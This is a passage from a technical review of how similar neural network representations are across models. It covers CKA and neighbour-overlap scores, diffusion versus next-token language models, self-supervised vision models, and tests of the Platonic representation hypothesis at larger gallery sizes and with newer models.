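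Their measure is the cosine similarity between a token's vector at one layer and its vector at the next. This works only within a model, where each transformer layer adds its output to the incoming vector, so the fifth neuron of one layer corresponds to the fifth neuron of the next. The similarities show how much each layer changes the vectors, but two models could have identical similarities at every layer and unrelated representations.

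In LLaDA, the cosine stays above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13, then falls, and is lowest in the last eight layers. Qwen2.5 and Dream-7B have no such plateau, and their profiles are closely similar. The plateau makes LLaDA more tolerant of skipped layers. It kept 94% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the researchers skipped six of its 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 kept 42% with four of 28 layers skipped.

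Goel and colleagues conclude that the diffusion objective produces the plateau and that Dream-7B's starting weights matter more than its later diffusion training. But LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in training data and architecture, so something other than the objective may have caused the plateau. In that case, we would not expect diffusion training to produce a plateau in Dream-7B. Training a next-token model with LLaDA's architecture and data would tell these explanations apart. The researchers acknowledge that they lack a matched control, because LLaDA-8B was the only diffusion model they knew of that had been trained from scratch at a comparable scale.

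Dream-7B's similarity to Qwen2.5 is consistent with the biomedical result that an earlier stage of training leaves lasting traces. Measuring that similarity fully would require computing CKA or neighbour overlap both between Dream-7B and Qwen2.5 and between Dream-7B and LLaDA.

Goel and colleagues decided against CKA because it compares whole sets of inputs, and they wanted a value for each token. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides a partial check on this choice. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, linear CKA between layers shows the same smooth progression as cosine similarity, and the cosine profile has a similar shape on three sets of arithmetic problems. These results strengthen the evidence that LLaDA's representations change smoothly across layers, but they cover only LLaDA models, so they don't test the contrast with next-token training.

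### Image networks with and without labels

Researchers can train an image network to predict the labels of photographs or, in self-supervised training, to learn from the same photographs without labels. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes matching pairs by creating two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours.

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) used CKA to compare SimCLR with a classifier and found that their representations were similar in the intermediate layers but diverged in the last few. The paper attributes the divergence to the final layers adapting to each objective. SimCLR's final layers learn to ignore alterations made to the training images, while the classifier's arrange images by class. The two training runs also used different sets of alterations, so part of the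 divergence could come from that difference rather than from the objectives.

A study of only the last layer would therefore find that the objective matters a great deal, while a study of the middle layers would find that it matters little. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) found that other self-supervised methods also differed most from the classifier in the final layer.

That paper also found that whether models were trained with labels is a poor guide to which ones are similar. The classifier was more similar to DeepCluster than two self-supervised methods, MoCo and Barlow Twins, were to each other. This makes sense because DeepCluster groups images into clusters and trains the network to predict each image's cluster, which is close to classification with invented labels. A useful baseline is that SimCLR networks trained for different lengths of time were more similar to each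 other than to any network trained with another method, even though their accuracy differed by several percentage points.

These results suggest that each method produces distinct representations, but *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) reports the opposite. It compares methods that separate different images, such as SimCLR, with methods that make the network's output dimensions carry different information, such as VICReg. The CKA between methods was very similar to the CKA between runs of one method, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of the objective. The paper contrasts its result with the low values in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*.

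Differences in training recipe could explain the disagreement. The original version of SimCLR performed much worse than the other methods, but the duality paper used a tuned version that caught up with VICReg. If the duality paper's networks shared more of their settings than the networks in the earlier comparison, the earlier differences may have come partly from settings such as the learning rate and the choice of image alterations. In that case, comparing MoCo with Barlow Twins compares whole training recipes, not just objectives.

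The result also depends on the score. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) compares SimCLR and a classifier on CIFAR-10. Their CKA similarity was lower than that of two networks trained on the same objective from different random starting weights. The paper also used model stitching, which attaches the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connecting layer and checks whether the combined network still classifies well. It did, whichever network supplied the early layers, so the two networks were equivalent by this test.

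Both results can be correct. The connecting layer can learn to rotate and stretch one network's activations until the other network can use them, and stretching can lower CKA. Changes other than the objective also affect CKA. In the same paper, the CKA between a network trained on 5,000 images and one trained on 25,000 fell as low as 0 in some layers. A low CKA between networks trained on different objectives is therefore hard to interpret if they also trained on different amounts of data.

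### Filling in hidden parts of an image

Most of the methods in the dispute over self-supervised training are joint-embedding methods, which train a network to give similar vectors to two versions of an image. Masked image modelling instead trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared vision transformers trained with reconstruction and joint-embedding objectives. The two groups learned significantly dissimilar features, while models with similar objectives learned similar features even when their architectures differed. Fine-tuning the reconstruction models moved their features towards those of the joint-embedding models.

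This helps to reconcile the earlier results. Two objectives that both reward a network for ignoring crops and colour changes can produce nearly the same representation, while a network trained to restore pixels has to preserve information that networks trained on the other two discard. The effect of changing the objective therefore depends on how much the objectives differ, and a single answer for all pairs of objectives would average over very different cases.

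Studies of masked image modelling often compare layers within a model instead of comparing models with each other. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) computed CKA between the layers within each of three vision transformers of the same size. One was trained with SimMIM, which restores hidden pixels, one as a classifier, and one with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. CKA between layers ranged from 0.9 to 1.0 in the SimMIM model and from 0.5 to 1.0 in the classifier. The contrastive model resembled the SimMIM model in this respect.

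By other measures, the contrastive model resembled the classifier. In both, attention spread over longer distances in the higher layers, and the attention heads (the parts of a layer that each compute a separate attention pattern) became nearly alike in the last three layers, while the SimMIM model's heads remained diverse. Whether contrastive training makes a network more like a classifier or a masked model therefore depends on the property measured.

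Xie and colleagues tested the CKA result by shuffling the pretrained layers before fine-tuning. On human pose estimation, the classifier's score fell from 75.8 to 74.9 and the masked model's from 75.5 to 75.2. The masked model lost less, as its higher CKA between layers would suggest, but both losses are small. As with LLaDA, the model trained to restore hidden parts of its input has unusually similar layers. The contrastive model also has high CKA between layers, so masking alone may not explain the similarity.

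### Large collections of vision models

Huh and colleagues' experiment on 78 vision models covers more objectives at once, but they designed it to test whether more capable models have more similar representations. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representation for each of 19 image classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best accuracy among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and averaged the mutual k-NN overlap within each group, using ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes.

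On average, models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours. Chance overlap is 0.01 at any width, so layer width can't explain the increase. The collection includes one untrained network but no repeated runs of a single recipe, so we can't tell how much overlap to expect between models trained the same way.

The mixture of models makes it difficult to attribute any of the results to the objective. The 60 contrastive networks, all ResNets (a standard design for image networks), account for 1,770 of the 3,003 possible pairs. Only 136 pairs consist of two vision transformers, the models whose objectives vary. The ResNets trained on synthetic images probably solve few tasks, and there is little reason to expect two of them trained on different synthetic images to represent photographs similarly. The low overlap among weak models may therefore reflect their training data. Strong models may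 be similar because they were trained on natural photographs and share a design.

In this collection, highly capable models tend to agree with each other across several objectives. We can't tell from the experiment how much less a masked autoencoder and a classifier, for example, agree than two classifiers do.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* uses a better balance of objectives. Ciernik and colleagues' 64 models comprise 30 classifiers, 20 self-supervised models and 14 image-text models such as CLIP. Their title refers to a specific quantity, which they compute in three steps:

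1. Compute linear CKA for every pair of models on one dataset, using up to 10,000 images.
2. Do the same on another dataset.
3. Correlate the two lists of CKA values.

A high correlation means the pairs of models that are most alike on one dataset are also the most alike on the other. Across all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Similarities were most consistent for self-supervised models and least consistent between image-text models and classifiers. Architecture and model size mattered less than the training objective.

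The correlation between similarity scores on two datasets measures how consistent the scores are, not how similar the models are. Suppose that three pairs of models have CKA values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one dataset and 0.25, 0.45 and 0.85 on another. The correlation is 0.98, although one pair has low similarity on both datasets. If three other pairs score 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 on the first dataset and 0.86, 0.84 and 0.85 on the second, the correlation is −0.5, although all three pairs are highly similar on both datasets and no score changes by more than 0.02.

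The spread of CKA values within a group affects the correlation, so it matters for interpreting the ranking of objectives. The image-text models are generally very similar to one another. The self-supervised models range from a network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles to DINOv2, so their similarities probably vary more, which would by itself raise the correlation. Ciernik and colleagues mention the variety of self-supervised tasks as a possible reason for the result. This variety could also explain why, to their surprise, when they compared a single image-text model or classifier with each group, its similarities were more consistent with the self-supervised group than with its own.

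Those single-model comparisons were an attempt to control for architecture. For each of the three kinds of objective, the researchers chose a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer, and the pattern held for both architectures. Training data remained a confound, because no image-text model in the collection was trained on ImageNet and every model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k was a classifier.

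Training data can matter even when the objective stays fixed. In a separate test, Ciernik and colleagues compared four network designs, each trained as a classifier on either ImageNet or Places-365. Pairs trained on Places-365 had more consistent similarities than pairs trained on ImageNet.

The main pattern held when the researchers replaced linear CKA with RSA or with CKA using a narrow RBF kernel, but some rankings changed. With the narrow kernel, classifiers were more consistent among themselves than image-text models were, the reverse of the result with linear CKA. The choice of layer could also matter. The researchers used the layer before the output for classifiers and a pooled layer for many of the self-supervised models, and they note that the pooled layer may be further from the task the model trained on.

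The collection contains most of what a cleaner test would need. Ten of its 64 models are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1k, nine with different self-supervised methods and one as a classifier, although their training recipes also differ. Their CKA values appear as colours in a heatmap of all the models. The collection has no second run of any method, so one can't tell how much of a difference to expect from the seed alone.

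### The values side by side

The CKA values for language models in this table are 1 minus the reported gap. "Between" scores compare two models, and "within" scores compare layers of one model.

| Comparison | Score | Result | Baseline | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between biomedical ModernBERT models, with and without a next-token stage | Linear CKA, 500 texts | 0.44 | 0.50 for two seeds | Both finish on masked prediction |
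| The same, larger model | Linear CKA | 0.33 | No overall seed figure | Longer training than the smaller model |
| Gemma-3 after a masked stage | Linear CKA | 0.74 | None | Different family and language from ModernBERT |
| Between translation, masked and next-token transformers | Projection-weighted CCA distance | Much larger than the baseline | Two random starts | What each position can see |
| Within LLaDA-8B, neighbouring layers 1–13 | Cosine | Above 0.95 | No matched next-token model | Data, architecture |
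| Between SimCLR and a classifier, CIFAR-10 | CKA | Less similar than the baseline | Two random starts | Training recipe |
| Between self-supervised image methods | CKA | Close to the baseline | Runs of one method | Methods share a similar aim |
| Within a SimMIM vision transformer | CKA | 0.9–1.0 | 0.5–1.0 within a classifier | Not a comparison between models |
| Between 78 vision models | Mutual k-NN, k = 10, 1,000 images | Rises with tasks solved | Chance is 0.01, no repeated runs | Data, architecture |
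| Between 64 vision models, across datasets | Correlation of CKA values | 0.76 on average | None | Data, spread of similarities |

Rows that use different similarity scores can't be ranked against each other. LLaDA's cosine of 0.95 compares LLaDA only with itself, so it doesn't show that LLaDA is more similar to a next-token model than the biomedical models are to each other. The correlation of 0.76 could come from models whose CKA is low on every dataset, and a large projection-weighted CCA distance means low similarity. The three CKA values for language models use the same score, but they come from models of different sizes and families, and only the 0.44 has a seed baseline.

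## How strong is the alignment between language and vision models, and does it rise with capability?

Language models and vision models take different inputs, so researchers compare them on photographs paired with captions. Their objectives also differ more than in most comparisons within one modality, because the language model learned to predict the next token and the vision model learned to label, restore or match pictures. Two teams have since repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with other similarity scores.

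### Captions and photographs from Wikipedia

The inputs were 1,024 images with their captions from WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia. The language models came from three families of next-token predictors: BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA. The vision models were vision transformers of various sizes:

- classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K
- masked autoencoders
- DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels
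- CLIP models
- CLIP models with further training as classifiers on ImageNet-12K

For each pair of models, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the captions through the language model and the images through the vision model, and keep one vector per input from every layer. For language models this is the average over tokens. For vision models it is the vector of the class token, an extra position whose vector stands for the whole image.
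2. Cap unusually large activations and scale each vector to length 1.
3. Compute mutual k-NN with k = 10, comparing each caption's nearest captions with the matching image's nearest images.
4. Repeat this for every combination of layers and keep the highest score.

The researchers also prompted the language model with the caption, asked it to complete a sentence about what the image shows, and used the last token's vector. The trend was similar, but the scores were slightly lower.

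Huh and colleagues measured capability by how well each language model predicted 4 million tokens of web text. The unit is bits per byte, which is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, divided by the length of the text in bytes. If a model gives a four-byte word a probability of 1/4, encoding the word takes two bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens. The horizontal axis of their graph is 1 minus this number, so better models are further to the right.

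### What rose, and how far

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. Huh and colleagues describe this relationship as linear, but plot the lines without giving a slope. The highest alignment score was 0.16. Better vision models also agreed more closely with language models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared newer language models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, on their alignment with DINOv2 and their accuracy on two tests. Accuracy on Hellaswag, a test of common sense, rose roughly linearly with alignment. Accuracy on the maths problems of GSM8K stayed low at low alignment and then climbed quickly. These results fit the idea that more capable models are more aligned, but larger models tend to do better on almost any test, so the results don't show that alignment contributes anything beyond size.

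With CKA, the researchers found only "a very weak trend". They then computed CKNNA, which restricts CKA to shared neighbours, for different values of k. The trend was inconclusive at k = 1,024, where CKNNA is the same as CKA, and became clearer as k shrank. The graph shows each rise from the smallest model in standard deviations, so it doesn't show how large the scores were.

### The calibrated rerun on 204 pairs

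Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kinds of models and the same number of image-caption pairs. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 combinations. They calibrated each score, accounting for the search for the best layer, and computed the correlation between the scores and the language models' capability ranks.

| Score | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
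|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Linear CKA, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Their table lists the fourth row as the RV coefficient, the older name for linear CKA. They computed it and Procrustes only for the four DINOv2 models because calibrating these scores takes much more computation. On the same 48 pairs, Procrustes lost slightly less of its trend than CKA did, although comparing its 0.39 with CKA's 0.45 on all 204 pairs would suggest the opposite.

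The raw correlation of 0.86 for linear CKA can be consistent with Huh and colleagues' "very weak trend", because a correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. CKA could rise steadily with capability, but only slightly. The two teams may also have processed the activations differently.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in CKA "largely disappears" after calibration. For linear CKA, a correlation of 0.45 with capability remains, but capability then accounts for about 20% of the variation in the score instead of 74%. For debiased CKA, no trend remains. Shi and colleagues' objection that calibration may have removed a real trend is therefore hard to dismiss for linear CKA, but any such trend is too weak to appear in debiased CKA, which estimates the same quantity differently.

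Calibration was almost certain to leave the correlation for mutual k-NN nearly unchanged, because it subtracts nearly the same chance level from every pair of models' score. With CKA, calibration lowers the large models' scores more than the small models'. The rerun therefore confirms that layer width and the search over layers didn't produce the rise in neighbour overlap, but it isn't independent evidence that the models are converging.

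Calibration hardly changes the level of neighbour overlap either. Gröger and colleagues tabulate the correlations but only plot the calibrated scores, so we have to estimate the highest one. With a chance maximum of about 0.013, a raw score of 0.16 becomes (0.16 − 0.013)/(1 − 0.013), or about 0.15. We can't estimate calibrated CKA as simply, because each pair of models has its own threshold.

All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual k-NN. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. The overall arrangement of inputs is therefore similar to some extent in language and vision models, but the evidence that this similarity grows with capability mostly disappeared.

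Neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability for all five groups of vision models, so the rise doesn't depend on one vision objective. It also rose when the researchers replaced the images with 1,024 videos and their descriptions. The exception was VideoMAE, a video model trained to restore hidden parts of clips, for which overlap rose only with the two largest versions. The smaller versions seemed to limit the agreement no matter how good the language model was.

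### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic claim with a narrower one, named after Aristotle, that models "are converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". On their project page, they summarise this as growing agreement on "who is near whom".

They say this refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it. If two models had identical distances between all inputs, they would also have identical neighbours, so complete convergence in the Platonic sense implies convergence in the Aristotelian sense, but not the reverse. Earlier reports of convergence that relied on shared neighbours, including Huh and colleagues' main result, are compatible with both kinds of convergence.

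Agreement on the overall arrangement guarantees agreement on neighbours only when the match is exact. In the example with animals and vehicles, two models could have a CKA near 1 and share only about 2% of their neighbours. The two hypotheses can therefore differ at any point short of complete convergence. The evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis also falls short of its claim, as it does for the Platonic one, because full convergence on shared neighbourhoods would mean an overlap near 1 and the reported overlap is 0.16.

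As part of their narrower claim, Gröger and colleagues argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They base this on CKA with an RBF kernel, which gives more weight to short distances when its bandwidth σ is small. At the narrowest bandwidth, 0.1, raw scores were close to 1 and calibrated scores fell to about zero. This is weak evidence that models disagree about distances, because nearly any two models get a raw score close to 1 at such a narrow bandwidth, so the test has almost no room to detect agreement.

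At a bandwidth of 0.5, the calibrated scores rose with the language model's size, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest models. At bandwidths of 2 and 5, they were significantly above chance but grew little. Mutual k-NN scores also grew most clearly with few neighbours. With k = 100, which covers about a tenth of the inputs, even the raw scores levelled off for larger models.

### Is the difference about scale or about distances?

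*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) points out that mutual k-NN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual k-NN compares small neighbourhoods and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar they are. If one score rises with capability and the other doesn't, either difference could be the cause.

To separate the two, the researchers needed a score that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all inputs into one network with the smallest total length. One way to build it is:

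1. Sort all pairs of inputs from the closest to the furthest apart.
2. Go down the list and link each pair, unless earlier links already connect the two inputs directly or through others.
3. Stop when every input is connected. With n inputs, this takes n − 1 links.

The spanning-tree score is the number of links that appear in both models' trees, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. In the toy case with four animals and vehicles, model A's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse and horse to truck. Model B's tree has the same three links, although horse and truck are 5 apart in A and 1 apart in B. The score is therefore 1, while linear CKA is 0.79 and mutual k-NN with one neighbour is 0.75. For unrelated models, the expected score is 2/n. With 1,024 inputs, that is about two shared links out of 1,023.

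The researchers calibrated this score as Gröger and colleagues had and applied it to the same kind of grid of 204 model pairs. All the pairs scored significantly above chance, and the score generally rose with the size of both the language model and the vision model. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as mutual k-NN did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers concluded that agreement on which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the representations' global structure.

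The spanning tree is less global than this suggests. If no two distances are tied, the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that pair comes up on the list before any other pair containing the input. Each such link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so at least half of the tree's links are between nearest neighbours. Much of the spanning-tree score therefore measures the same thing as mutual k-NN with k = 1, so a high correlation between the two is unsurprising. If the inputs form two widely separated groups, only one of the 1,023 links crosses the gap. Two models could then place the groups at very different distances from each other and still have nearly the same tree.

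The researchers call the tree "global" because its links together connect the whole set of inputs, though they acknowledge that individual links may join nearby inputs. They also note that the tree is only one form of global structure and that others may converge differently. Their result weakens the claim that models agree only within neighbourhoods, but it doesn't establish that they agree on the large-scale arrangement of inputs.

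### Requiring the distances to agree

The second half of the design keeps the same neighbours and links but gives less credit to those whose lengths differ between the models. Each model's distances are first divided by their 90th percentile, which puts both models on a similar scale. A link that both models share then counts not as 1 but as

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets the strictness. If one length is r times the other, with r at least 1, the weight is r to the power −1/τ. A smaller τ punishes the same mismatch more severely.

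| Difference between the two lengths | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.39 | below 0.001 |
| One is twice the other | 0.50 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

The next table shows how much of the original alignment remained at each setting, averaged over the 204 pairs. "Trend" is the rank correlation between a language model's size and the score, computed within each family of language models and then averaged.

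| Strictness | Alignment left, neighbours | Alignment left, spanning tree | Trend, neighbours | Trend, spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| τ = 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The paper points out that the percentages have to fall as τ shrinks, because every weight is at most 1 and a stricter setting lowers all of them. The drop therefore doesn't show that distances disagree badly. The figures for neighbours fit a simple model in which mismatches in log distance follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.16. The average weight is then τ/(τ + 0.16), which gives 86%, 38% and 5.9% at the first three settings. On this rough estimate, the two models place shared neighbours at distances that differ by about 17% on average,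 and most of the alignment disappears at τ = 0.01 because that setting requires agreement to within about 1%.

Whether 17% is a lot depends on how much distances vary. In representations with many dimensions, most distances can be similar, so even unrelated models might come close. The experiments pair language models only with image or video models, so we don't know how much alignment two vision models would keep under the same demands.

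The weakening trend is more informative. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a stricter setting shrank all scores by the same factor. Instead, as the settings became stricter, the order of the scores followed model size less closely. To test whether this was chance, the researchers tried every possible reassignment of model sizes within the families, which accounts for the same models appearing in many pairs. The decline was significant for language and vision models and for both neighbours and spanning trees.

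The pattern also appears with other measures of closeness. At τ = 0.01, about 5% of the alignment was left with cosine similarity and about 3% with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data. The same weakening appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. There is therefore strong evidence that larger models agree more on which inputs are close together, but much weaker evidence that they agree more on how close those inputs are.

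### A trend can be strong while the level stays low

The correlation of 0.85 between neighbour overlap and capability shows that overlap tends to rise with capability, but not that overlap is high. Suppose that the scores of twelve language models rise in equal steps from 0.05 to 0.16 as the models become more capable, and that those of another twelve rise in equal steps from 0.40 to 0.95. The correlation is 1 in both groups, but the best model shares, on average, fewer than two of its ten neighbours with the vision model in the first group and more than nine in the second.

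Statistical significance doesn't show how strong the alignment is either. With only twelve models, a correlation of 0.85 would have a p-value below 0.001, however low their alignment scores were. In the strictness experiment, neighbour alignment at τ = 0.001 had fallen to 0.7% of its original level, yet all 204 pairs were still significantly above chance. A pair that started at 0.15 would then score about 0.001.

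A steady rise would still matter if it could continue until the models shared most of their neighbours. But a straight line on Huh and colleagues' graph can rise only so far, because the language-modelling score on the horizontal axis has a limit. Bits per byte can't go below 0, so the score can't exceed 1, and it must stay below 1 for real text, which is never fully predictable.

We can't calculate that point without the slope, but we can illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers. If alignment rose from 0.06 to 0.16 as the language-modelling score rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the same line would reach 0.36 at a perfect score of 1. For models to share nine of ten neighbours at that score, the line would have to be more than three times as steep from 0.6 onward.

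## Does the alignment survive larger test sets, finer neighbourhoods and newer models?

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, as did Gröger and colleagues in their rerun, so an input's ten nearest neighbours were the closest 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pairs. At the largest size, ten neighbours are less than one item in a million, so the models' representations have to match on much finer distinctions.

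### Ten neighbours out of 1,024

One query is a photograph captioned "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" (a Dutch island). Among 1,024 captions, the ten that OpenLLaMA places nearest include a Welsh beach, a Swiss mountain and a brewpub. Among a million captions, the nearest ten are five views or maps of the island and five lighthouses elsewhere. With the larger set, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rises from 0.50 to 0.76 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.80 to 0.91 for DINOv2.

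Two models can share a neighbour in a sparse gallery just because it contains no better candidate for either. When a denser gallery contains many good candidates, the models may rank them by different criteria. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car seen from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in a different pose.

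Suppose that two models sort inputs into the same 100 topics of equal size but arrange the inputs within each topic independently. With 1,024 inputs, a topic has about ten members, so an input's ten nearest neighbours are nearly the whole topic and the overlap is close to 1. With 15 million inputs, a topic has 150,000 members and the two models' choices of ten rarely coincide, so the overlap falls to about 0.00007, although the models agree no less than before. If we always compare the nearest 1% of inputs instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stays near 1 at both sizes.

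### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, first to a million pairs from WIT and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They removed repeated captions and near-identical images, which would otherwise produce easy matches. These are the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, with chance calculated as k/(n − 1):

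| Gallery | k | Mutual k-NN | Chance | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 12,000 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 | 15,000 |

With 1,024 queries, a score of 0.001 means that the two models agree on the nearest neighbour of a single query. A score of 0.008 means that they share about 82 of a possible 10,240 neighbours. Most of the remaining matches in the two largest galleries are near-duplicates that the filtering missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

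To check whether any two models' scores would fall this way in a dense gallery, Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models within one modality. No same-modality pair lost more than half of its score over the range in which the language-vision score for k = 1 fell about fifty-fold. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35% to 45%. These are lenient controls because the models in each pair share a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP, which differ in both objective and data, are a stricter control. They agreed less than the same-family pairs, but their score still fell far less than the language-vision score.

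The researchers also checked several other explanations for the fall:

- They had chosen the best pair of layers on the small gallery and reused it on the larger ones. Choosing again at each of six sizes, up to a million, gave the same decline, and so did calibrated scores.
- The original captions are short. When they had Google's Gemini write new ones for a million images, averaging 478 words, the scores rose at every size but still fell as the gallery grew.
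- Larger versions of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA didn't prevent the decline. Nor did replacing DINOv2 with CLIP or another vision model, or OpenLLaMA with Gemma or Mistral.
- Language models compared with a video model and with an audio model showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

When k was 1% of the gallery, however, the score stayed stable at every size, as in the 100-topic example. At 15 million pairs, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours.

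### Far above chance, but close to zero

The ratio of agreement to chance is the score multiplied by roughly n/k, so it grows with the gallery unless the score falls just as fast. This is why the last column of the table rises from 14 times chance in the small gallery to 12,000 times chance in the large one, even though the score falls. The ratio's maximum also grows, from about 100 to 1.5 million. (Koepke and colleagues give about 800 times chance instead of 12,000, but a score of 0.008 would be 800 times chance in a gallery of one million, not 15 million.)

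The ratio does show that the remaining agreement can't come only from a few broad topics. If both models picked their ten neighbours at random from a common pool, an overlap of 0.008 would require a pool of 1,250 items, less than 0.01% of the gallery, which would be fairly fine agreement. But this calculation assumes that the matches are spread evenly over the queries, and near-duplicates probably account for many of them. Two models that agree only on near-duplicates and broad topics could reach the same average, so their agreement apart from near-duplicates is at most as fine as the pool size implies.

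### The trend with capability at a million pairs

Whether neighbour overlap rises with language-model capability also depends on the gallery. Koepke and colleagues reproduced this trend with ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs. With ten neighbours among a million pairs, the differences between language models narrowed and the trend disappeared. With 10,000 neighbours, or 1% of the million, the trend came back and largely matched the original.

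More capable language models therefore agree better with DINOv2 about which 1% of the images are most like a given one, but there is no sign that they agree better about the ten closest images in a million. A weak trend could be hard to see at this scale, particularly for k = 1, where the score may depend on one or two queries. The test is therefore stronger evidence that fine agreement is low for all the models than that it doesn't rise with capability.

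### Do newer language models continue the trend?

The 19 language models in this part of the original study range from BLOOMZ to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Koepke and colleagues added 36 more recent ones, including Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both from 2025. They returned to the original set-up of ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so a change in gallery size can't affect the results. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line relating alignment to benchmark score across the original 19 models, then used it to predict the alignment of the newer models.

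They scored the line's predictions with R², which compares their squared errors with those from always guessing the newer models' average alignment. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the line does no better than that guess, and a negative value means it does worse. Each value below is an average over four sizes of DINOv2.

| Benchmark | Original 19 models | 36 newer models | Newer base models only |
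|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Wikitext (next-token prediction) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 |

The trend partly continues on the first two benchmarks and fails on the other four. Koepke and colleagues claimed more broadly in the first version of their paper, from April 2026, that the trend "does not hold for newer models". In the current version, they say that it saturates on reasoning benchmarks.

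A negative R² shows that the line fails but not how badly. If the newer models all have an overlap of about 0.15, give or take 0.01, and the line predicts 0.17, the prediction is off by only about 0.02, yet R² is −4. Large negative values can therefore arise when the newer models are all about equally aligned. The smooth curves that the researchers fitted to all 55 models for RSA and CKA are better evidence for a plateau. On every benchmark, these curves flatten over the range that the newer models cover.

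GSM8K is also a poor test of whether alignment rises linearly with accuracy, because accuracy on it climbed quickly only at higher alignment. As accuracy increases, alignment therefore rises at first and then flattens, so a line fitted to the weaker models should predict too much alignment for the stronger ones. This doesn't apply to ARC, where the line described the original models well.

The last column of the table shows whether post-training could explain the departure from the line. Many recent models go through instruction tuning or learn from another model's reasoning, which could move their representations away from those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues compared 25 recent base models, which have had no such training, with 20 that have. The base models don't follow the line either, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. They also write that the gap between the two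 groups has no consistent direction, but their R² values are lower for the post-trained models on all six benchmarks. On GSM8K, R² is −11.0 for those models and −5.1 for the base models. Post-training may therefore make the departure larger, although R² values for groups with different spreads aren't strictly comparable.

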